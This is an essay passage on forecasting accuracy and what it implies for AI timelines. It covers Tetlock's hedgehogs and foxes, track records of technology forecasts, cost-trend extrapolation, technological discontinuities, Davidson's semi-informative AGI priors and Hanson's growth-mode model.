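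Tetlock scored two kinds of accuracy. A forecaster has good *calibration* if the events she calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. She has good *discrimination* if the events she thinks likely happen more often than the ones she thinks unlikely. To calculate both, group her forecasts by the probability she gave. Let w(j) be the share of her forecasts in group j, p(j) the probability she gave them, f(j) the share of them that came true, and f the share of all her forecasts that came true. Then

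calibration error = Σ w(j)·(p(j) − f(j))²

discrimination = Σ w(j)·(f(j) − f)²

Suppose a forecaster gives 50 events a 20% chance and another 50 an 80% chance, and 10 of the first group and 30 of the second happen. Only 60% of the second group happened, so her calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. The overall frequency is 40%, so her discrimination is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.04. A colleague who knows the base rate and gives every event a 40% chance has no calibration error, but he also has no discrimination because all his forecasts are the same. Her average squared error is 0.22 and his is 0.24, so she is slightly more accurate despite her worse calibration.

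*Hedgehog* and *fox* come from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who took them from a line by the Greek poet Archilochus: the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place each expert on a scale between the two. Overcoming Bias' *Quiz* reprints 13 items from it. Experts scored closer to the hedgehog end if they thought we were close to finding simple explanations of politics, or disliked questions with many possible answers. They scored closer to the fox end if they thought politics was more like a cloud than a clock, or liked to hear other opinions after making up their minds. None of the items is about how many historical precedents a person uses.

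Foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination, as Collins notes in *Expert Political judgment*. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives composite scores from the book, on which higher is better and the average expert gets zero:

| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Expansive base rate from the recent past | −0.045 |
| Restrictive base rate from the recent past | −0.025 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
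| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| Base rate for the whole period, including the events to be forecast | 0.00 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Extrapolation from each case's own past | 0.025 to 0.035 |
| Statistical models using several past values (autoregressive distributed lag) | 0.07 |

The best foxes' forecasts explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs' explained less than 7%. This comparison overstates the foxes' advantage because it uses the best foxes and the worst hedgehogs. The statistical models explained 47% on average, so even the best foxes were further behind the models than they were ahead of the worst hedgehogs.

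These scores weaken the case for citing Tetlock in favour of base rates. The two rules that applied the frequencies of the recent past did worse than guessing, and one of them tied with the hedgehogs. Even a rule that used the correct frequencies, which nobody could have known in advance, only matched the average expert. The rules that beat everyone extrapolated from each case's own past instead of using a reference class.

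### Hedgehogs in their own field

Tetlock found that hedgehogs forecast less accurately in their own field than outside it, whereas foxes were more accurate in their own field, as one would expect. LeCompte, in his review *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that hedgehog experts were notably weak at long-range forecasts. He suggests that their accuracy fell the further they projected a rigid view of the world, and that greater knowledge may have made them less flexible. Many people who write about AI resemble this group, because they use one theory they know well to forecast decades ahead in their own subject.

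*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, though not on every topic. The study compared specialists with generalists, not hedgehogs with foxes, so its results don't conflict with the book, but they do make it harder to blame the hedgehogs' long-range errors on specialised knowledge alone.

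Experts of all kinds predicted too much change, but hedgehogs did so more than foxes, and this caused much of their disadvantage. Most things stayed the same during the period, so a fox who expected little change was usually right. Expecting little change would be less useful for forecasting a technology that transformed the economy, but we can't tell from Tetlock's data how much less.

### An hour of training

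Tetlock's later work tested whether forecasters could learn better habits. Between 2011 and 2015 his team, the Good Judgment Project, competed in tournaments run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Thousands of volunteers forecast events such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The project randomly assigned some of them to a training course of an hour or less. The course taught them to find *comparison classes* (the project's name for reference classes), average several estimates, use statistical models and watch for common biases.

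The scores measured squared error on a scale from 0 to 2. Someone who says 50% to every yes-or-no question gets 0.5. In the second year, untrained forecasters averaged 0.39 and trained ones 0.34, an improvement of 12%. In the other three years, training reduced the error by 10%, 6% and 7%. Because forecasters were randomly assigned to training, these results are much better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison of hedgehogs with foxes.

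The experiment shows that the course as a whole worked. In the first year, a third group took a different course on how to question assumptions, identify causes and imagine best and worst cases. That group improved by 11%, against 10% for the group that learned about comparison classes, and the difference wasn't significant. Training in something other than base rates can evidently help just as much, at least in the first year.

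In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of the course's principles they had used in each explanation of a forecast. They ticked the box for comparison classes on only 580 of 6,714 explanations, but those forecasts were unusually good, with a standardised error of 0.17, compared with 0.37 when no box was ticked. When forecasters ticked the box for considering other perspectives, which sounds like the most foxlike habit on the list, the error was 0.63. This doesn't show that the habit does harm, because people may turn to other perspectives mainly when a question confuses them. The result for comparison classes doesn't show that they help either, because good forecasters may simply use them more.

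Evidence is mixed on whether open-minded forecasters are more accurate. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) lists open-mindedness among the key predictors of accuracy, along with cognitive ability and political knowledge. But in the four years of training experiments, scores on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking were never a significant predictor, whereas numeracy usually was.

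### What accurate forecasters write

Ticked boxes are a poor record of how people think. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (2022), Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues described the ticked-box evidence that Chang and co-authors published in 2016 as far from decisive. They looked instead at what forecasters wrote when they first answered a question. They trained a program on 200 explanations, half of which used a comparison class, and it learned to look for words such as "year", "last", "average" and "than". Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.52. A second program measured *dialectical complexity*, roughly how much a writer weighs competing views.

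The researchers then checked whether forecasters who scored highly on these measures were also more accurate:

| | Good Judgment, 2011–15 | A later IARPA tournament, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations analysed | 69,263 | 27,507 |
| Correlation of comparison classes with accuracy | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Correlation of dialectical complexity with accuracy | 0.28 | 0.20 |

These effects are modest. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy, and one of 0.18 for about 3%. If both measures follow a bell curve and we pick two forecasters at random, the one who uses comparison classes more will be more accurate about 60% of the time in the first tournament and 56% in the second.

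Effort may explain part of this. In the 2019 data, people who wrote more also scored higher on both measures, although length alone predicted accuracy less well than either measure did. After allowing for the length of the explanation, training raised the comparison-class score by only about 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale, which is a small change to account for a 6–12% improvement.

A bigger problem for the choice between one precedent and many is that the program looks for words like "last" and "year". Its counts can show that good forecasters refer to the past more often, but not whether they count many cases or think hard about one. Karvetski and colleagues illustrate the outside view with a question about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong-un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored.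 Another noted that the last known launch of this kind had been in 2017. The second explanation is the paper's example of the outside view, but it mentions only one past event and draws on North Korea's own record rather than on a class of similar countries.

### Is the forecaster with twenty technologies a fox?

A fox, in Tetlock's sense, uses several models, compares analogies and notices when they conflict. His results don't support calling the student of electrification a hedgehog and her colleague with the long list a fox. Someone who answers every question about AI with "new technologies take decades" has one big idea, even if he calculated it from twenty cases. Like the man who gives every event a 40% chance, he may be well calibrated over a long series of technologies, but he can't tell a fast one from a slow one. In Tetlock's data, rules that applied one past frequency to everything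 did no better than the hedgehogs.

The student of electrification may be foxlike. She could use electrification to think about the lag in productivity, the Baruch Plan for international control, and something else for the job market. Her response to contrary evidence is a better guide to her style than the number of precedents she started with. LeCompte reports that when events proved them wrong, Tetlock's hedgehogs changed their minds by only 19% of the amount that probability theory required, and foxes by 59%. Suppose she is 80% confident that AI will take at least twenty years to raise productivity, and then sees evidence that should lower her confidence to 50%. A typical hedgehog would still be 74% confident, and a typical fox 62%.

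Foxes were also more inclined to look for flaws in analogies, so a good fox wouldn't simply add more precedents to the list and average them. Having many ideas can even make forecasts worse. Tetlock gave some of his experts several detailed scenarios to consider before they forecast. Hedgehogs dismissed the ones that didn't fit their theories, and their accuracy didn't change. Foxes took the scenarios seriously and became less accurate. They tended to raise the probability of each scenario until the total exceeded 100%. Someone would make this mistake by giving a 40% chance to each of three outcomes for AI: spreading as slowly as electricity, spreading as fast as the smartphone, and stalling. The scenario course in the Good Judgment tournament taught people that probabilities have to add up to 100%, which may be one reason it helped.

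The tournament questions differed greatly from most questions about AI. Those in the 2019 tournament stayed open for 97 days on average. Of the 399 questions, 70% were about politics and international relations and only 15 were about technology. One of those 15 was about an agreement between two Italian telecoms companies, and another was about nuclear accidents. Nobody can look up how often a general-purpose AI has entered an economy, whereas the forecasters could look up how often North Korea had tested missiles or how many presidents had lost office. They also learned the answers within months.

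Karvetski and colleagues warn that a crude comparison class may group cases that don't belong together, and that insight into an unusual decision maker sometimes predicts better. They expect the outside view to be more accurate in the long run, but that is of limited help to someone with a single question about AI. The tournaments still give her a reason to check what happened before and to write down the best case against her own view, since both habits are associated with accuracy on many different questions. Superforecasters have also made predictions about AI benchmarks, which are more direct evidence.

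### Calling the rare event

Hedgehogs have a reasonable defence. If most years bring little change, a forecaster can score well by always predicting more of the same and still miss the few events that matter most. Hedgehogs are bolder, giving probabilities of 0% or 100% more often than foxes do, and Tschoegl and Armstrong note that they were occasionally very right. A person with one theory of why AI will transform the economy might be wrong about most details and right about the one change that everyone else missed.

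Tetlock gave forecasters extra credit for bold predictions that came true. According to LeCompte, no reasonable amount of credit made up for the bold predictions that failed.

A forecaster's most famous success can also mislead people about her skill. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgement. They derive this from a formal model and find the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in professional forecasts. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, this is because people who overreact to the signals they receive are more likely to make extreme forecasts. Kahneman and Tversky's editor would overreact in the same way if she left her hunch about a novel uncorrected.

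Suppose, for example, that markets crash in 5 years out of 100. Careful forecasters predict a crash in 20% of the crash years and 1% of the others. Rash forecasters predict one in 60% of the crash years and 30% of the others. If there are a hundred of each, then 20 careful and 60 rash forecasters will have predicted a typical crash, so three quarters of those who got it right are rash. Over the 100 years, though, each careful forecaster is wrong in about 5 years and each rash one in about 30.

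Denrell and Fang's argument is about what one success shows when nobody has looked at the rest of the record, and it doesn't show that bold forecasters are useless. In the example, the rash forecasters catch two more crashes per century but raise about 28 more false alarms. If missing a crash does more than 14 times as much harm as a false alarm, acting on the rash forecasts is better than acting on the careful ones. People who worry about catastrophes from AI often think the harms are at least that unequal. But a crash follows only about 10% of the rash forecasters' alarms, so a listener can do better than obey every alarm by treating each one as a 10% chance of a crash and preparing accordingly.

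The economist John Cochrane offers a different defence in *In Defense of the Hedgehogs*. He concedes that nobody can forecast an economy well, but argues that economists are fairly good at predicting what a given policy would do. In his view, hedgehogs such as Milton Friedman were good at this because they held to a few clear principles. Tetlock mostly tested forecasts of what will happen, whereas the electrification story arguably leads to a forecast about the effect of a particular choice, that firms which buy AI without reorganising will gain little. The economist Robin Hanson grants in *New Tests for Hedgehogs*, on Overcoming Bias, that Tetlock's data leave room for claims like Cochrane's. He has also complained that hedgehogs can go on claiming to be more accurate because nobody pays for contests large enough to test them.

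### Several hedgehogs at once

A listener who consults several hedgehogs doesn't need any of them to be accurate. Tschoegl and Armstrong point out that in Tetlock's data, the hedgehogs' average forecast was close to the foxes' average. Individual hedgehogs made large errors, but the optimists' and pessimists' errors roughly cancelled out.

Tschoegl saw investors use this while he was working as an economist for a Swiss bank in Tokyo. His clients wanted to know the most likely outcome and the range of possible ones, and they had time to talk to only a few people. He sums up their strategy as consulting four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog, then calculating the mean and standard deviation of the six forecasts. If the foxes expect growth of 1.5%, 2%, 2% and 2.5%, and the hedgehogs expect −2% and 6%, the mean is 2% with or without the hedgehogs. But including the hedgehogs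 raises the standard deviation from about 0.4 to about 2.5 percentage points, so consulting only foxes would have made the future look much more certain than it was.

Tschoegl and Armstrong also cite experiments in which people who sincerely disagreed made others think harder about opposing arguments than devil's advocates did. This is a reason to want a discussion to include people who really believe that AI will follow the pattern of electricity and people who really believe it won't. A fox who lists both possibilities without committing to one may be more accurate than either believer, but less likely to make others check the weak points in their own views.

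The range of forecasts from such a panel depends on who is on it. A more extreme pair of hedgehogs would have given Tschoegl's clients a larger standard deviation even if the economy were the same. The errors of Tetlock's hedgehogs probably cancelled because they held many different theories, but two hedgehogs, one arguing from electricity and the other from railways, may share the same bias.

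## How well have past technologies predicted new ones?

Tetlock's tournament questions closed within months, but forecasting when AI will reach a certain ability, or how fast it will improve, usually means looking ten or more years ahead. Technologists have published such long-range forecasts since at least the 1960s, so researchers can now check which ones came true.

### Scoring old forecasts

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) checked published forecasts that gave a year for a particular event. A forecast counted as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 38–39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead were correct, but only 14% of those for eleven years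 or more, even though longer forecasts had wider windows. Of the nine attributes the study compared, only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

Events came earlier than forecast about as often as they came later, so a standard correction wouldn't work for these forecasts. Flyvbjerg could correct the budgets of British roads by adding a standard percentage because most of the errors were in the same direction.

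Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, got a far better result for forecasts that looked even further ahead. They took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from works written in the 1990s, one of which was an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists rated how true each statement was, from 0 to 1, and the average rating was 0.76.

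Much of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from how the studies scored forecasts. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if anyone in any developed country had demonstrated a working system, put it on sale or fielded it experimentally by 2020. If a forecaster in 1995 expected a weapon in 2020 and it appeared in 2005, they counted the forecast as a success. Fye and colleagues would have counted it as a miss, because the weapon came fifteen years early and their rule allowed seven and a half. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "it is possible, if research goes well" became a plain prediction.

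Some of the forecasters' statements were easy to satisfy, such as "A system will use automated target recognition". The judges had to guess what a forecaster had meant when they already knew what engineers had built, which made it tempting to choose the reading that came true. The overall score also depends on what counts as success. It rises from 76% to 81% if every statement rated at least half true counts as correct, and to 89% if a forecast only had to point to a promising direction for research. None of these scores includes technologies that none of the forecasters predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this omission a more serious limitation than the vague wording.

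New Space Economy's *BryceTech forecasting retrospective analysis and what it says about predicting technology* (2026) describes a similar review that left out vague forecasts. To be scored, a forecast has to be specific enough to turn out false, such as a claim that driverless vehicles will do a particular military supply job by a certain year. Almost any later development would confirm a claim that robotics will become more important. But leaving out vague forecasts means the score covers only forecasters who were willing to be specific.

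These studies also don't compare the forecasters with a simple rule. Someone who listed only weapons already in development could have scored well in Kott and Perconti's study without any insight into the future. Tetlock could show that his experts did worse than simple extrapolation, but we can't tell from a hit rate alone whether these technologists did better or worse than it.

The comparisons between technologies are more trustworthy, because the same judges applied the same rule to all of them. Kott and Perconti's forecasters scored 0.87 on sensing, computing and communication, and 0.65 on weapons, armour and vehicles. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Fewer than half had arrived by 2000, but about 80% of those in computing and communication had.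 Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they couldn't explain why. Albright's explanation is that computing costs were already falling steadily in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

### Futurists and insiders

Dan Luu (2022), in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, graded the predictions of well-known futurists from a Wikipedia list. He was much stricter than Kott and Perconti, counting a prediction as correct only if it was true as written. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was right on 4 of 59 predictions (7%), although an associate had claimed 86% for the same predictions. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3%, and Patrick Dixon got 10%, the best score among the futurists whose predictions were specific enough to grade.

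Luu thinks the futurists failed because they applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they barely understood. Dixon, for example, correctly predicted in 1998 that phone lines would get cheaper, and concluded that homes would have many by 2005. But mobile phones and the internet gave people little reason to want a second line. The forecaster with twenty technologies could make the same mistake by assuming that firms will respond to cheaper AI by buying more of what they buy today.

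Luu contrasts the futurists with people who knew their subject in detail. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon, made nine predictions about software in 2004, and Luu scores them at 50%. Luu also praises internal memos from the 1990s in which Microsoft employees foresaw that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system. The memos gave no dates, so he couldn't score them the same way.

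This is weaker evidence for expertise than it appears from the percentages. Luu chose the successful forecasters from memory after every futurist on the list had done badly, and he admits that this may have biased the comparison. He defends choosing Yegge by pointing out that Yegge stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him. But the sample is only nine predictions, and Yegge mostly looked five to ten years ahead. Detailed knowledge didn't always help. Steve Ballmer had as much information as earlier Microsoft executives, but he said the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market.

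If Luu is right, his results also don't favour a close precedent over a reference class, because the experts he admires knew the field they were making predictions about. Yegge, for example, knew software, so he didn't need to compare it with electric motors.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, judges the record more favourably. On his blog Cold Takes, he writes that science-fiction writers such as Arthur C. Clarke were fallible but not guessing blindly, though he grants that there is no clear benchmark for a good score. Luu accuses him of rounding up. They disagree, for instance, about a set of ratings that volunteers gave to 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Of all the individual ratings, 12% were "true". Averaging the ratings for each prediction first makes only three of the 105 predictions, or 3%, true. Because the choice of scoring method can change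 the result fourfold, it is hard to say whether futurists deserve any trust.

### Fifty-three falling costs

Cost records can be used to test forecasts without interpreting a forecaster's words. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, milk and many industrial chemicals, to find out how reliable the simplest forecast would have been, that each technology's cost would keep falling at its recent rate. The best-known trend of this kind is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

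They put themselves in some past year, used only the data available then, and forecast later costs. The forecast for the logarithm of the cost, τ years ahead, is

forecast = log of today's cost + μτ

where μ is the average yearly change in the log of the cost over the last m years. If the yearly changes vary around their average with standard deviation K, independently of one another, then

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

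apart from a correction for having to estimate K. The τ in the brackets is there because each year's accidents add to those of the years before. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the trend, which does more harm the further ahead one looks. With five past changes, the bracket is 5 + 5 = 10 for a forecast five years ahead and 20 + 80 = 100 for one of twenty years. Most of the error in the long forecast therefore comes from having the wrong rate, and a longer record reduces it.

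Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 such forecasts up to twenty years ahead. The actual squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied, because a year of unusually fast progress tended to be followed by another. When they corrected for this in the same way for every technology, the predicted spread of errors matched the actual spread well.

Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes in the cost of solar panels, with an average fall of about 10% a year and a K of 0.15. A panel cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, so the central forecast for 2030 is about $0.15. With the correction, the 95% range runs from roughly $0.02 to $1.13. They put the chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5%; without the correction, it would be about 1%.

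This method takes the rate of progress from each technology's own past and uses the other technologies as a reference class to estimate how much to trust that rate. A base rate for the speed of progress would have been nearly useless, since costs fell by about 2% a year for milk, 39% for transistors and 57% for DNA sequencing. This may be why simple extrapolation also beat base rates in Tetlock's data.

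The test uses some hindsight. Farmer and Lafond were interested in improving technologies, so they dropped the 13 of 66 whose costs hadn't fallen significantly over the whole record. One of these was nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster in the 1960s couldn't have known to leave it out, and experts went on underestimating the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three for decades. Anyone who applies the error bars to a young technology is assuming that its cost will fall significantly, as it did for the 53 technologies they kept.

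Under a rival rule, Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later tested this rule and found it only slightly more accurate than extrapolating cost over time. The two rules usually erred in the same direction.

### Experts against trend lines

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared these two rules with the judgement of energy specialists. For six energy technologies, they checked forecasts from various earlier years against actual costs in 2019. The rules' ranges captured the 2019 costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and the rules' central forecasts were closer. Despite their worse record, the experts were generally more confident, giving narrower ranges than the rules for costs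 in 2030. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, likewise report that reviews of past forecasts often find technology experts seriously overconfident.

Fear of ridicule may partly explain the experts' caution. Gambhir told Quartz, for its report on the study, that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though solar power has already had one. Experts with this worry may adjust their forecasts towards what colleagues find believable, a pressure that doesn't affect a formula.

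But the formulas also underestimated progress for almost all of the technologies. Meng and colleagues think that government policy and market changes had altered the whole energy sector, and no one could have seen this in any technology's past costs. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* quotes Meng and colleagues' warning that they studied one period and a group of related technologies. The six errors may therefore have a common cause, which would make them weaker evidence than six independent errors. Farmer and Lafond's broader collection shows no general tendency to underestimate progress, and in their longest forecasts real progress was slightly slower than predicted.

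Choosing a trend also leaves room for judgement. *The structure of technological learning* shows that equally defensible models of water electrolysis, a way of making hydrogen, can produce quite different cost forecasts even with the same learning rate. The forecast depends, for example, on whether the model assumes that production experience in one region lowers costs in another. Deciding whose experience to count is a version of the reference class problem.

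Experts seem more useful for judging what a technology is like than for forecasting its cost, which can be estimated from records of earlier technologies. In a method that Sievert and co-authors published in 2024, experts rate how complex a design is and how much customers need it adapted. The researchers then look up how fast costs fell for earlier technologies with similar ratings. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that the projected ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power. This check was retrospective and covered only those three technologies. Still, the division of labour resembles the one in structured analogies, where experts were better at rating precedents than at forecasting from them.

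All of these studies measure cost, which is much easier to forecast than a technology's effects. Someone studying electrification couldn't have predicted from the price of motors and electricity when owners would rebuild their factories.

### Sudden jumps

Trend extrapolation fails worst when a technology suddenly leaps ahead of its trend. AI Impacts, a project that studies the likely course of AI, looked for such leaps to judge whether AI might make one. It measured each leap in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a speed record had been rising by 1 km/h a year and a new aircraft beat it by 120 km/h, the leap would be worth 120 years.

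*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 37 technological trends. It finds ten events that clearly contributed more than a century of progress at the previous rate, and five more that clearly contributed between ten and a hundred years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) counts 53 smaller or less certain leaps in total. Among all these events, nuclear weapons made one of the largest leaps, increasing explosive power for a given weight by the equivalent of about 6,000 years of earlier progress.

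Ten of the 37 technologies made a huge leap, but that share probably overstates how common such leaps are among technologies in general, because the researchers were looking for them. They mostly examined technologies that somebody had suggested as likely examples, and Discover reported that they offered $50 to $500 for good ones.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to correct for this with a separate list of 50 technologies. Its author found 12 that seemed to have made a big leap, and guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter checks. That gives 4 in 50, or 8%, which the author thinks may still be too high. The 8% covers each technology's whole history, so it doesn't give the chance of a leap in the next ten years.

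The survey's firmest result is that technologies sometimes leap ahead by more than a century of progress at the previous rate, so nobody can rule out such a leap for AI just because technologies usually improve gradually. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts considered any particular large leap quite unlikely by default. It found the arguments that AI is an exception unconvincing, but did not consider them refuted.

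### Seventy years without success

Cost trends don't show when a technology that doesn't exist yet will arrive. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) tried to estimate when *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) would arrive from little more than the number of years people had spent trying to build it. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He counted the years from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field.

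Suppose each year of research has the same unknown chance of success. Before any research, the forecaster picks p, the chance of success in the first year. Each year of failure is a sign that the task is harder than she may have thought, so she lowers her estimate. In the version Davidson used, the chance in the next year after n failures is

1/(β + n + 1), where β = 1/p − 1

With p = 1/300, β is 299. The chance is 1/300 in the first year and 1/370 after 70 failures. Multiplying the chances of failure for m further years cancels nearly everything and leaves (β + n)/(β + n + m). The chance of at least one success in those m years is therefore

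m/(β + n + m)

By 2026 researchers had been trying for about 70 years. The rule gives a probability of 10/(299 + 70 + 10) = 10/379, or about 2.6%, for the ten years to 2036.

The difficult step is choosing p, and Davidson used reference classes for it. They included ambitious technologies that a field of science or engineering was explicitly trying to develop, technologies that transformed work and society, and notable mathematical conjectures that people had set out to prove. The first class leads to p through the share of such projects that succeed within, say, fifty years. The following table applies the rule to four possible shares:

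| Share of the class that succeeds within 50 years | First-year chance p | AGI in the next 10 years | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1/50 | 7.8% | 38% |
| 34% | 1/100 | 5.6% | 30% |
| 14% | 1/300 | 2.6% | 17% |
| 5% | 1/1000 | 0.9% | 6% |

The ten-year forecast differs more than eightfold between the top and bottom rows. Every row uses the same evidence about AI, 70 years without success, so almost all of the difference comes from deciding which past projects AGI resembles. The records of those projects are poor. People remember the ambitious technologies that worked, but many of the failures are forgotten or never had a name, so a list made from memory will probably make p too high.

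A class made up only of technologies that transformed society contains no failures, so the forecaster has to use it differently. Suppose two such technologies arrive per century and there is a one-in-six chance that the next one will be AGI. The yearly chance of AGI is then 0.02/6, which is again 1/300. But the one-in-six chance is a guess about AI, and the class provides no evidence for it.

The rule also caps the ten-year chance at 10/80, or 12.5%, however optimistic the reference class, because even a forecaster who expected almost certain success in 1957 has to account for 70 failures since then. Getting a higher number requires changing what counts as an attempt.

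Davidson also counted attempts by the amount of research or computing power instead of by calendar year. Both had grown fast, so this choice changes the result. If one attempt is an average year's worth of research since 1956, and the next ten years bring as much research as the past seventy, then the same p of 1/300 per attempt gives a chance of success of 70/(299 + 70 + 70), or 16%, compared with 2.6% when counting years. Like the count by years, this calculation uses no information about AI's abilities.

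Davidson's central estimate in 2021 was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other plausible choices gave anything from 1% to 18%. Counting calendar years alone with p = 1/300 would have given about 4%, so his other choices doubled the result. For 2100, his central estimate was 20%, with a range of 5–35%. He presented the method as one approach among others and called the result "semi-informative" because it uses so little evidence. He also explored versions in which AGI might be impossible or require several separate successes.

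The calendar rule's estimate has barely changed since 2021. In 2021, after 65 failed years, it gave 2.7% for the following ten years, and in 2026 it gives 2.6%. The rule counts the years between as five more failures, however much AI systems improved in them. That is reasonable for a starting point to be adjusted for other evidence, but quoting 8%, or 2.6%, as a complete forecast today would be a serious error.

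Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that the framework treats the development of AGI as a series of separate attempts, each of which succeeds or fails. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that there was no clear first attempt and no sensible probability to assign to it, and called the result useless. The objection has some force, since engineers who improve a system step by step aren't repeating the same trial every year. The framework treats twenty years of partial progress the same as twenty years without any.

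Another reader, commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, argued that the starting point should favour earlier dates. If the number of people who ask when AI will arrive keeps doubling, most of them will ask shortly before it arrives, so anyone asking now is probably close to that date. This assumes that we are typical of everyone who will ever ask, which is another choice of reference class.

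Davidson later turned to studying how AI progress happens. Forethought, the research group he joined, lists *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion (but they will slow it down)* among its 2026 articles. Whether that is right depends on how much data AI research needs and how fast AI systems can produce it. The number of years since Dartmouth doesn't help estimate either.

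## Why do outside views on AI disagree?

In Davidson's method, choosing a different reference class can change the estimated chance of AGI within ten years about eightfold. Other people who forecast from past cases disagree even about whether AI will matter. The economist Robin Hanson groups AI with the beginnings of farming and industry, and concludes that the world economy may one day double every few weeks. Others group it with religious prophecies of a new world and conclude that very little will happen. Hanson's main opponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thinks we can't predict what AI will do from any reference class.

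### An economy that doubles in two weeks

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described history as a few long eras, each with a steady growth rate, separated by accelerations. He used 54 estimates of world economic output over the past two million years. For the time before that, he used the growth of the largest animal brains. His preferred model gives these doubling times:

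| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

The economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. In his model, the shift to industry is slow and unfinished, and the doubling time eventually falls to 6.3 years. If there is one more acceleration, as large as one of the three in the table, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

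The estimate is less precise than it looks, because three speed-ups that happen to be similar are a poor guide to how much a fourth could differ. If speed-ups follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a standard 95% prediction interval for the next doubling time runs from three days to eight weeks. The first speed-up also compares animal brains with human economies, which are not really the same quantity. Without it, only two speed-ups are left, and the interval runs from under an hour to twelve years.

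The forecast depends on the choice of curve as well. Hanson also fitted a simpler model that splits the industrial era in two, with doubling times of 58 and 15 years. It fits the record almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. But some of the past speed-ups are much smaller in this model, so the next doubling time could be anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years.

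Hanson checked both models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting growth to 2000. The simpler model forecast that output would grow 35-fold, and his preferred model forecast 22-fold growth. Output actually grew 37-fold. A harder test is to predict the industrial growth rate from the eras before it. A forecaster in 1700 who divided farming's doubling time of 909 years by either of the two earlier speed-ups would have expected an economy that doubles every four to six years. The actual figure was 15 years, so her forecast would have been too fast, but much closer than if she had assumed no change. This counts in Hanson's favour, though he chose the eras after industry had arrived.

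The data are also thin. Hanson relied on two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC, and in *Testing My Growth Model* he calls the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor". Others see a different pattern in similar figures. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the first doubling of output after the year 0 took 1,000 years, and the next ones took about 600, 200, 100 and 40, which looks more like continuous acceleration than separate eras. But doubling times stopped getting shorter around 1975. Hanson had tried a curve of this kind, but it fitted much worse, with an average error of 10%, and made output infinite in 2004. In a discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, a researcher who had modelled the same history doubted that sophisticated mathematics gave more insight than verbal debate, because the data are so bad.

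### What puts AI in the class?

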